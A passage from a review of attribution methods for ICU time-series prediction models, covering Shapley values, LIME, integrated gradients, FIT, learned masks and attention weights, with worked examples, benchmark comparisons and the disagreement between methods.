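where M is the number of inputs, k is how many are present and C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the linear model has to match the risk exactly at both. In the two-input example, it matches 0.1 and 0.8 and misses the other two risks by 0.1 each, which again gives scores of 0.4 and 0.3.

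Recurrent networks need an extra step because their output also depends on the internal state left by earlier hours. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) describe a study of ICU deaths that held this state fixed and varied only the current measurements, so the earlier hours got no scores. Their own method replaces values throughout the sequence with averages from the training data. It can score a variable across all time steps, a time step across all variables, or one variable at one time step. They used it to explain a model that detects bank fraud.

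Calculating exact Shapley values for 48 separate hours would require evaluating 2⁴⁸ subsets, about 281 trillion. TimeSHAP reduces this number by merging older time steps. Working back from the latest time step, it splits the record in two at each one and calculates a Shapley value for each part, which takes only four subsets per split. Once the older part's value falls below a threshold, TimeSHAP treats that part as a single input. Merging the first 36 hours would leave 13 inputs and 8,192 subsets.

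The user sets the threshold, and the total for the older part can be small even when it includes large positive and negative effects, because they cancel out. TimeSHAP gives a single cell (one variable at one time step) its own score only if both the variable and the time step are important.

Later versions adapt the idea to clinical data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to irregular ICU records and explains each prediction made during the stay using the time steps up to that point. *DynSurvX* (2026), which explains survival predictions, first scores a variable's whole trajectory and then divides it into intervals to find when the variable mattered.

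### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one patient with a simple one. It makes many altered copies of the record, runs the model on each and fits a linear model g, whose coefficients become the scores. The fit minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the squared error of g, weighted by π so that copies close to the original count more. Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps most coefficients at zero.

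KernelSHAP is a special case of LIME with no penalty and the weights given above. LIME lets the user choose the weights, which affect the scores. If all four combinations in the example have equal weight, LIME gives scores of 0.4 and 0.3, but its linear model predicts 0.75 for the patient instead of 0.8. If each missing finding halves a combination's weight, the scores become 0.43 and 0.33. The more steeply the weights fall with each missing finding, the closer LIME's scores get to occlusion's 0.5 and 0.4.

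The user also chooses whether to fit the probability or its log-odds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a linear model can output any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Fitting log-odds avoids this mismatch, but the scores are then changes in log-odds, which are harder to explain to a doctor than changes in risk. In the example, with equal weights, the scores would be about 2.0 and 1.6.

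*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that random sampling also adds variation, so two runs on the same patient can produce different scores. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 samples per prediction. The 48-hour grid has far more cells than that, so with 200 samples the penalty would largely determine which cells get a score.

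### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the predicted risk changes as one input changes slightly. It takes little computation, but it can be zero for an input that matters. If the predicted risk rises with lactate only up to a certain level, a patient whose lactate is far above that level has a lactate gradient of zero, because a slightly lower lactate would not change the predicted risk.

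Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the patient's record x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, a and b both equal α at each point on the line. The gradient for low pressure is 0.3 + 0.2b, which averages 0.4 along the line. The gradient for lactate is 0.2 + 0.2a, which averages 0.3. Integrated gradients therefore give the same scores as Shapley values here. In general, the scores from integrated gradients also add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline's.

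Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the two ends of the line. The number of calculations doesn't depend on the number of cells, which is a big advantage for long records. However, the line passes through inputs that no patient has, such as "half" a low blood pressure in the example.

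Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the 1, because only the smaller number affects the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their kind to satisfy certain conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom (2023) has since proved uniqueness under several other sets of conditions.

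*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for a purely linear model with a zero baseline. The methods therefore disagree in the risk example only because of the 0.2ab term. The result also applies to DeepLIFT, which is related to integrated gradients but runs faster. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for the patient with those for the baseline, layer by layer. Its drawback is that it can give different scores for two networks with identical predictions.

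### How the baseline changes the scores

So far the baseline has been a patient with neither finding. Other choices give different scores for the same patient and the same model (low pressure first, then lactate):

| Baseline | Its risk | Shapley values and integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Halfway (a = b = 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.225 and 0.175 | 0.25 and 0.2 |
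| Low pressure, normal lactate | 0.4 | 0 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.4 |

Low pressure is the more important finding in the first two rows and has no importance in the third. All the rows are correct, because each compares the patient with a different baseline patient. The third would suit a doctor who already knows about the low pressure and wants to know what else has raised the risk. But if a display shows the scores without the baseline, the doctor can't see whom the patient is being compared with.

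Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a prediction near zero, such as a black image for a model that recognises objects. Intensive care has no obvious equivalent. The 48-hour model receives each variable with its average subtracted, so a grid of zeros represents an average ICU patient, who is already seriously ill. A grid of healthy values would have a lower risk, but the training data probably include few patients with such values, so the model's output for them may be unreliable.

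### Shifts in the predicted risk

The methods so far explain why a risk is high. *Feature Importance in Time* (FIT), which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, developed for clinical series, explains why a prediction has moved. Its score for a measurement i at time t is

KL(p_now ‖ p_before) − KL(p_now ‖ p_i)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far apart two predictions are. The prediction p_now uses all the data up to time t, p_before uses only the earlier data, and p_i uses the earlier data plus measurement i. The first term is the total shift in the prediction, and the second is the part of that shift not explained by measurement i.

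Suppose the patient's blood pressure and lactate were normal an hour ago and both are now abnormal, raising her predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.8. The total shift is 1.36. With the new blood pressure and a normal lactate filled in, the predicted risk would be 0.4, which is 0.33 from the full prediction on the same measure. Low blood pressure therefore scores 1.36 − 0.33 = 1.03, and the same calculation gives lactate 0.83. These scores are not shares of risk, and their sum is larger than the total shift. A score can also be negative, if the measurement alone moves the prediction further from its final value.

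FIT needs a generator to fill in the measurements it leaves out. The generator is a second network, which the user first has to train to produce plausible values from the patient's earlier data and the measurement under study. FIT draws many of these values, runs the model on each and averages the predictions, so a poor generator will distort every score.

FIT scores a measurement only by its effect on the prediction at the same time step, so it can miss delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, extended the idea with WinIT, which covers a window of later predictions. WinIT also deals with the fact that neighbouring readings repeat much of the same information. It removes a variable from hour s to hour t, then from hour s + 1 to hour t, and takes the difference between the two effects as the importance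 of hour s:

I(s, t) = effect of removing hours s to t − effect of removing hours s + 1 to t

In a hypothetical case, a drop in blood pressure at hour 20 raises the predicted risk at hour 22. Removing the pressures from hours 20 to 22 changes that prediction by 0.30, and removing only those from hours 21 and 22 changes it by 0.05. The reading at hour 20 therefore scores the difference, 0.25, for its effect at hour 22. WinIT averages such scores over a window whose length the user chooses.

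*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes FIT and WinIT as sound in structure but only partly reliable in their results, and suggests improving those results with better generators.

### Learned masks

A mask is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each cell of the record. A 1 keeps the measurement, and a 0 replaces it completely. An optimiser adjusts the mask to hide as much of the record as possible while keeping the model's prediction nearly the same. The cells left visible are the important ones.

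Dynamask replaces hidden values with a blurred version of the same variable, such as a moving average. If the blood pressure is 62 and the moving average is 68, a mask value of 0.5 turns the reading into 65. As Yadav and Subbian describe it, the optimisation balances three aims: preserving the prediction, hiding most cells, and making the mask change smoothly over time. The user sets the weight of each aim, and the optimisation must be run separately for every record.

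Blurring works poorly on laboratory data when gaps are filled by carrying the last value forward. A lactate value carried forward for 12 hours is constant, so replacing it with a moving average changes nothing. The mask could therefore give those cells a score of zero even if the model depended on them heavily.

ExtremalMask trains the replacement values together with the mask instead of using a fixed blur, so the values can depend on the whole record. This is more flexible, but the user has to trust another trained component.

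### Attention weights

Some networks contain attention layers, which calculate weights for different parts of the input. The model produces these weights whenever it runs, so using them as importance scores takes almost no extra computation. RETAIN, a model designed for sequences of hospital visits, has two sets of attention weights, one for time steps and one for variables.

Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, used this approach for 10,616 ICU patients with heart and vascular disease. Their model predicted death within seven days from 48 variables over the first ten hours. At each hour t, it calculates

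a = softmax(x · W)

Here x is the list of measurements, W is a matrix of trained weights, and softmax turns the result into positive numbers that sum to 1. The model multiplies each measurement by its attention weight and passes the products to a recurrent network.

Two vasopressors, noradrenaline and phenylephrine, had the highest attention weights averaged over time and patients, followed by creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Gandin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the weights and the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same patients. They took this as support for interpreting attention as importance. The correlation shows that the highly weighted variables are useful for predicting death, but it is weaker evidence of how the recurrent network used them, because the regression is a different model.

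A network can undo its attention weighting in the next layer. For example, an attention weight of 0.1 followed by multiplication by 10 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 followed by multiplication by 2. Attention weights also have no sign, so they can't distinguish a measurement that raised the risk from one that lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the weights give an incomplete picture of a recurrent network because information can also reach the output through the network's memory.

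Gradient-weighted attention, developed by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, addresses part of this problem. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight and combines the results across the network. If an hour receives 60% of the attention but changing that weight would barely change the predicted risk, the hour scores close to zero. Fan and colleagues found this version far more faithful than most alternatives. The method works only for models with attention layers, so it can't be used on the 48-hour model.

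### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the record that would alter the prediction. In the example, with an alarm threshold of 0.5, either a normal lactate (predicted risk 0.4) or a normal blood pressure (predicted risk 0.3) would turn off the alarm, so the method needs a rule for choosing between them. The result describes the model's output for a different record, so a doctor can't read it as the effect of treatment. Raising the blood pressure with noradrenaline, for example, would not make this patient the same as one whose pressure had never fallen.

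Example-based explanations show cases instead of scores. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) select short segments from a dataset to illustrate how a model behaves in general. Their algorithm ranks segments by features such as a steep trend, a sudden change or a value outside the normal range. It then repeatedly adds a high-ranking segment that differs most from those already chosen. They showed three ICU clinicians such a selection for a model that predicts heart rate. Users can also run an attribution method on the selected segments, which is better than running it on patients picked for convenience.

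### What to put in place of a removed measurement

Most models can't run with a hole in the input, so nearly every method above needs a replacement value. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, measured how much the choice matters for a model trained on MIMIC-III. They removed measurements in order of their attribution scores and added up the changes in the prediction. They also measured how far the replacements were from the values a generative model would have expected:

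| Replacement | Total change in prediction | Distance from expected values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Previous value | 12.98 | 0.093 |

The same measurements appear more than twice as influential when replaced with zeros as when replaced with the previous value. Much of the difference probably comes from the model reacting to unrealistic inputs. But when a variable changes slowly, its previous value is almost the same as the one it replaces, so the replacement removes very little information.

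Another choice is whether the replacement value should fit the patient's other measurements. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average prediction for patients who share the known values, but suggest treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation practical. The two versions can give very different scores.

Suppose half of all patients have both low pressure and high lactate, and the other half have neither. The average risk is 0.45. Because the two findings always occur together, the expected risk given either one is 0.8. For a patient with both, each finding therefore has a Shapley value of 0.175. The values would be the same for the model 0.1 + 0.7a, where a is 1 if pressure is low and 0 otherwise, even though that model doesn't use lactate.

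Treating the inputs as independent correctly gives lactate a score of zero in that model, but it requires running the model on patients with low pressure and normal lactate, a combination that doesn't occur in these data. This approach is better for auditing what the model computes, provided the model's output for such combinations is sensible. *DynSHAP* (2026) is designed to account for dependence over time in models that predict survival. On simulated data, it helped identify the right variables for one model but not for another.

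### Missing values that carry information

Gaps in ICU records can be informative, but attribution methods handle them poorly once software has filled them.

Nobody measured troponin in the invented 48-hour patient, so her troponin column holds the population median in every hour. A baseline of zeros represents the population average. A few patients with very high troponin pull the average well above the median, so her filled-in values lie below the baseline. If the model associates high troponin with death, integrated gradients could attribute a lower risk to her low troponin, although she never had the test.

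Models that take in separate events have no filled-in values, so a lactate result can be removed by deleting it. But this also removes the sign that a doctor was worried enough to order the test. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 31% with the actual lactate of 2.4, 27% with a normal lactate and 22% with no lactate test. The high value then accounts for 4 percentage points and the presence of a test for 5. A method that only deletes the event would give lactate a score of 9 points, and a doctor would probably assume that all of it came from the value. Comparing the actual result with a normal one, and a normal one with no test, separates the two effects.

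Rarely measured variables can also dominate the scores. *GARLIC* (2026), a study of an attention-based ICU model, found that variables with fewer observations tended to get disproportionately high importance per observation. In patients who had the outcome being predicted, these observations often coincided with sharp rises in risk. This pattern may reflect what the model learned, but the scores can't show whether the model relied on the test result or on the fact that the test was ordered.

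### Models that predict every few minutes

In the Swiss task, a model makes up to 2,016 predictions for one patient in a week, and each can have its own grid of 2,016 × 231 scores. A full week can therefore produce about 940 million scores. Yadav and Subbian found no clear way to combine these grids into one account of how a patient deteriorated.

In two patients who were already in circulatory failure, the scores from gradient-based methods, SHAP and occlusion changed considerably between consecutive predictions within five minutes, although the patients' condition probably had not. The gradient and SHAP methods also gave most of the importance to the current time step and almost none to the hours before. Some of the grids from occlusion and similar methods included scores for later measurements, which this model cannot use.

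Dynamask and ExtremalMask produced smoother grids, with scores that rose as the failure approached, and Yadav and Subbian recommend them for this reason. But Dynamask's optimisation rewards smoothness, so it would tend to produce a smooth grid for any model. If a model reacts abruptly to each new reading, the jumpy grid is the faithful one. Yadav and Subbian compared the grids visually and for only two patients, so their comparison can't show whether the smooth or the jumpy grids are more faithful to the model.

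Another option is to explain the change between two predictions. As Kim, Mun and colleagues point out, a sepsis risk of 50% is good news if it was 90% before and bad news if it was 10%. Their framework subtracts the earlier prediction from the current one and applies existing attribution methods to the difference. This should also reduce the importance of carried-forward values, because a score for the latest time step reflects only what has changed since the previous one.

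The baseline matters here too. Suppose the patient in the two-input example had only low blood pressure an hour ago, with a risk of 0.4, and now also has high lactate, with a risk of 0.8. If the baseline is a patient with neither finding, the Shapley values for low pressure and lactate were 0.3 and 0 an hour ago and are 0.4 and 0.3 now. Subtracting the earlier values from the current ones attributes 0.1 of the rise in risk to low pressure and 0.3 to lactate. If the baseline is the patient's own state an hour ago, low pressure scores 0 and lactate scores 0.4.

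SWING, a method by Kim, Mun and colleagues, is closer to the second approach. It uses integrated gradients but replaces the zero baseline with earlier windows of the patient's own record. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to explain changes between consecutive predictions in real time. The patient's earlier state is the more natural baseline for a doctor who wants to know what is new. The subtraction assigns 0.1 to an unchanged blood pressure because, in this model, low pressure adds more risk once lactate is high.

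## Tests of whether attributions reflect the model

Any attribution method will produce a grid of scores, whether or not those scores reflect the model. Researchers therefore test the scores by using them to predict how the model will behave. If the scores are faithful, changing a measurement with a high score should shift the predicted risk, and changing one with a low score should have little effect.

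### Removing the top-scored measurements

Most tests use two measures that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits to DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the inputs with the highest scores. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs. A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose an invented model starts from a risk of 0.1. It adds 0.3 for low blood pressure, 0.2 for high lactate, 0.1 for low urine output, 0.05 for a fast heart rate and 0.05 for fever. A patient with all five findings has a risk of 0.8. Method A ranks the findings in that order, and method B ranks them in reverse:

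| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top finding | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency, top two | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The results depend on how many inputs the test removes, so benchmarks often average comprehensiveness over several cut-offs. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without its top-scored inputs at cut-off k) ]

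K is the number of cut-offs. With cut-offs at one and two findings, method A has an AOPC of (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4 and method B has 0.075. For real records, the cut-offs are usually shares of the record, such as the top 10%, 20%, and so on up to 50%.

These measures use only the order of the scores. If a method ranked the findings correctly but gave blood pressure a score ten times too large, it would do as well as method A. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline risk. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. A method that attributed the whole rise of 0.7 to the fever would pass too.

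### Records that no patient could have

The invented model gives a sensible answer for any combination of findings, but a real model may not. A sufficiency test might keep a high lactate and a noradrenaline rate but remove every heart rate and blood pressure, a combination not found in any patient in the training data. If the prediction changes, the model may have lost evidence it needed, or its output may just be erratic for unfamiliar inputs. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes the same problem for explanation methods that alter correlated inputs.

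Some tests retrain the model on records with the top-scored inputs removed, so that the test records resemble its training data. But the retrained model may learn to rely on other measurements, so its performance is weak evidence of what the original model used. Retraining after erasure has the same drawback.

The tests may also unfairly penalise methods whose rankings remove different amounts of information, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns for language models. Something similar could happen with a lactate value that software has carried forward for 12 hours. If a method ranks all 12 copies at the top, the test removes the result completely. If another method ranks six copies at the top and fills the remaining places with other variables, the model can still use the six copies left behind. The second method would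 get little credit for the lactate, even if it had identified the right variable.

### Nine contests on MIMIC-IV

Fan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison across tasks. They predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

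The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, without bedside signals. The mortality task covered 137,778 patients, more than the number of ICU stays in the whole database, so many can't have been in intensive care. The results are best read as evidence about hospital records in general.

Fan and colleagues tested six attribution methods on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples: gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, LIME and GIM, a gradient method built for language models. Each method's score was comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), and the method with the higher score won each pairing. In the five-finding example, using the top two findings, method A would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and method B 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

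| Method | Wins against random scores | Wins against integrated gradients | Wins against KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Gradient-weighted attention was tested on only six pairings because StageNet has no suitable attention layer. It did worse than most of the other methods in only one pairing, the transformer predicting length of stay. That transformer had trained badly and was right only 24% of the time, compared with 59% for StageNet.

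LIME and DeepLIFT each lost to random scores in three of nine pairings. If the pairings were independent, a method no better than random would win six or more of the nine about a quarter of the time, so the table is weak evidence that either method works on these models. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP won all nine, which would happen by luck only about once in 500 tries. Their results are therefore much more convincing, although the counts don't show how large each win was.

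All three of DeepLIFT's losses were on models with attention. Fan and colleagues suggest that attention layers compensate when part of their input changes, which DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer comparison handles badly. LIME's result may be partly due to its limit of 200 altered copies per prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that poorly chosen settings can make LIME pick up noise instead of the model's behaviour. More copies might have helped, but would have required more computation.

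Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They call both methods computationally infeasible and recommend against them. Integrated gradients were 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

This claim seems right for an audit of a whole hospital population but too strong for a single patient. Three hundred hours is about 8 seconds per prediction, and a doctor could wait that long for an explanation of one alarm. At that speed, explaining every prediction from a model that predicts every five minutes would take more than four hours of computing for each patient-week.

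Fan and colleagues also suggest adding attention layers to models that lack them, so that the fastest method can be used. They concluded that this did not harm performance, although StageAttn's AUROC was slightly lower than StageNet's, at 0.944 versus 0.958 for death and 0.845 versus 0.860 for ketoacidosis.

### Two patients in Bern

Yadav and Subbian instead recommended the learned masks of Dynamask and ExtremalMask. When they applied 14 methods to the Swiss circulatory failure task, they relied on plots for two patients and didn't measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency. They chose these patients because both had complete seven-day records and more than one period of failure. The model was a small transformer that predicted the failures with an AUROC of 0.97.

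One complaint was that gradient, SHAP and occlusion scores changed a lot between predictions five minutes apart. To tell whether the methods or the model caused this, one would need to compare the change in scores with the change in predicted risk.

The choice of time steps makes a jump more likely. Both patients were already in circulatory failure at the steps compared, but the task is to predict failure before it starts. The model presumably had no training labels for such steps, so its output there may be unusually erratic.

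The scores for future measurements are much stronger evidence of a fault because their correct value is known. Yadav and Subbian built their model so that a prediction at one step cannot use anything recorded later. Replacing a later measurement leaves the earlier prediction unchanged, so the measurement's true score is zero. Yet grids from occlusion, ablation (which removes one input at a time) and permutation (which shuffles values) included non-zero scores for later steps. Occlusion cannot produce this result when applied to a single prediction, so the most likely cause is how the software combined effects across predictions. Anyone with a model of this kind can run the same check without assuming what a realistic patient looks like.

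The methods designed for time series also had problems. FIT's scores changed abruptly from step to step, while RETAIN's were smooth but tended to rise only after the failure had begun. The evidence for the learned masks comes from the same plots of two patients, which are enough to show that a fault can occur, as with the future measurements, but not that a method is reliable. Yadav and Subbian present their work as an aid to developing and debugging models rather than a source of bedside explanations.

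### Learned masks on five other models

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, measured what the Bern study left to visual inspection. They tested existing methods as baselines for a new one of their own. They used 48-hour ICU records from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, five models and three tasks: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days.

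In their main results, they replaced each removed measurement with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. Dynamask did better than random scores but worse than integrated gradients on every model. Its average AOPC ranged from 0.012 to 0.034 across the five models, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for random scores and 0.031 to 0.067 for integrated gradients.

ExtremalMask did no better than chance, and Yeo and colleagues left it out of the comparison. They blame their adaptation of it, because the method is designed for data on a dense, regular grid and their models take in separate, irregular events. The Swiss data are on such a grid, so this result doesn't directly contradict Yadav and Subbian. But it means a hospital with an event-based model can't assume the method will work.

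Yeo and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with two other ways of removing a measurement: deleting it outright, and replacing it with the variable's median in the training data. These are the AOPC values for two of the five models. The first sorts each value into bins, and the second, STraTS, takes in the raw values:

| Model and method | Deleted | Median | Nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
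| Binned: attention weights | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Binned: integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Binned: Dynamask | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Binned: random scores | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| STraTS: attention weights | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| STraTS: integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| STraTS: Dynamask | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| STraTS: random scores | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

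On the binned model, attention weights do much better than integrated gradients when the test deletes measurements, but worse when it replaces them. On STraTS, Dynamask has the highest value of any method under deletion but does worse than integrated gradients under both kinds of replacement. Attention weights on STraTS do worse than random scores when the test replaces measurements with medians. Sampling error can't explain these reversals, since the standard deviations are all 0.006 or less.

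The summary figure of 0.034 for Dynamask on STraTS in the nearest-value test is doubtful. The appendix breaks the test down by task and dataset, and Dynamask's six results for STraTS there (0.033, 0.204, 0.048, 0.051, 0.085 and 0.116) average 0.09. For integrated gradients, the six results average 0.067, which matches the summary. If the detailed results are correct, Dynamask was the best method on STraTS in this test too, although it remains near the bottom on the binned model.

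The reversals between attention and integrated gradients may arise because deleting a result, unlike replacing its value, also removes the sign that somebody ordered the test. Yeo and colleagues ran integrated gradients with a median baseline, so its scores reflect how far each value is from a typical one, and integrated gradients does well when the evaluation changes values. Attention weights may depend more on whether an event is present. If so, each method could be faithful to a different aspect of the model.

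Dynamask's result on STraTS is harder to interpret. Yeo and colleagues fitted its masks using the same kind of removal as each test, so the masks were optimized for something close to the test. Its sufficiency was also negative on the MIMIC-IV mortality task. With all but the top 10% of measurements replaced, the model apparently made its original prediction more strongly than it did with the full record. The mask may have kept the evidence that mattered and removed distractions, or it may have kept an odd combination of inputs to which the model overreacts, and AOPC can't distinguish the two.

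Yeo and colleagues also measured plausibility. They used SOFA, a standard score for the severity of organ failure, to mark which measurements were abnormal enough to count as signs of illness, and checked whether each method gave those measurements high scores. On STraTS, WinIT did this best, with an AUROC of 0.621, but it was less faithful to the model than integrated gradients, with an AOPC of 0.032, less than half as high. A doctor comparing the two methods by eye would probably still have preferred WinIT.

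### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

A randomisation check replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers and runs the attribution method again. The random weights contain nothing learned from patient data, so the new attribution grid should look quite different from the original. If the two look much the same, the method is mostly displaying the structure of the input.

Some methods fail this check on images. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* reports that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a model's output, can look similar for trained and untrained networks. An edge in a scan can stand out in the map whether or not the network has learned to detect tumours.

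ICU records also have edges visible in the raw data, such as a drop in blood pressure or the jump that ends a flat stretch of carried-forward laboratory values. Applying Dynamask to an untrained network would be a good test of the smooth grids from Bern. If the scores were still smooth and still rose before the failure, the pattern would have come from Dynamask's smoothness setting and the patient's record. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the model's weights and still rank the measurements wrongly.

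### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of several methods explaining the same prediction differently. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they ran into it in their daily work. One measure is feature agreement, the share of top-ranked inputs that two methods have in common. Others are the correlation between the full rankings and the share of top inputs to which both methods assign the same direction of effect.

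*Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024) is an early clinical study of the problem. It used records from ordinary wards in Australian hospitals, not intensive care. One set of models predicted whether an adult's vital signs would trigger a red-flag alert within eight hours, and another predicted whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days. The study explained these predictions using SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers.

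The preprint *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) reports that the explanations for the alerts agreed on the most important variable in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top variable in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%.

The 84% is hard to reconcile with another result. Administrative variables such as length of stay ranked first in 37% of the SHAP explanations for boosted trees but in under 3% of the deep Taylor explanations for the neural network. If these figures cover the same patients, the explanations could have agreed for at most about 66% of them.

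These comparisons also mix disagreement between models with disagreement between explanation methods. Only conflicting explanations of the same model are evidence against the methods. SHAP for boosted trees and deep Taylor decomposition for a neural network explain different models, which may rely on different variables. Similarly, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a study by Stenwig and colleagues in which SHAP rankings for several ICU mortality models differed from one another and often from medical theory. Each ranking could still have been faithful to its own model.

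Brankovic and colleagues used data from a hospital system that, unusually, recorded which vital sign set off each alert. For every alert that the model predicted correctly, they compared that vital sign with the top variable in the explanation. The two matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on boosted trees, 69% for SHAP on the neural network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition. When they excluded explanations whose top variable was administrative, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80% for all three. They concluded that the explanations were not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but could help find faults in a model.

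That conclusion is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know what is about to go wrong with a patient, but the comparison can mislead as a test of faithfulness. If a model predicts a low-oxygen alert mainly from length of stay, an explanation that ranks length of stay first is correct about the model but counts as a mismatch. An explanation that ranks oxygen first counts as a match even though it is wrong about the model. The low figure for boosted trees may therefore be due more to the trees than to SHAP.

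*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could make models easier to explain, since the methods agree when a model is linear. But agreement alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. For example, if missing troponin values were filled in, two methods can agree on how much troponin contributed to a prediction for a patient who never had the test.

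### What a hospital can conclude when two methods disagree

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the same patient, one might rank lactate first and another might rank it well below blood pressure. The hospital should first check whether both methods use the same baseline, replacement values and output, since some methods explain the probability and others the log-odds. If any of these differ, both rankings may be correct because the methods measure different things.

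If two attribution methods disagree even though their settings match, the cause may be sampling. Rerunning each method with a new random seed shows how much its scores vary by chance, and a disagreement no larger than that variation needs no other explanation. More samples for KernelSHAP or more steps for integrated gradients may bring their scores closer together. If the scores still differ, the model probably contains interactions between variables for which the methods divide credit differently, or one of the implementations has a bug. Checking inputs whose correct score is known can help find such a bug. Measurements taken after the prediction should score zero, as should any variable that the model doesn't receive.

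Published rankings of methods are a poor guide because the order changes with the model and with how a test removes measurements. Integrated gradients have the best record across the two benchmarks, so they are a sensible starting point, but a hospital would still have to test them on its own model. It could take the records of several hundred past patients and remove the 10% of measurements that each method scores highest, first by deleting them, then by replacing them with medians, and then with the nearest values. The comparison should include random scores, and a method that can't beat them shouldn't be displayed. If one method does best under all three kinds of removal, the hospital has a good reason to prefer it for that model. If the order changes, any display of the scores should state what they compare the patient with.

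An attribution method that clearly outperforms another is only better on average, and its explanation for a particular patient can still be wrong. When two methods disagree about a single measurement, such as lactate, it is simpler to rerun the model with a normal value and then with the test absent. Both attributions may be defensible if one reflects the value and the other reflects the decision to order the test.

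## Codes whose parts are given a clinical meaning in advance

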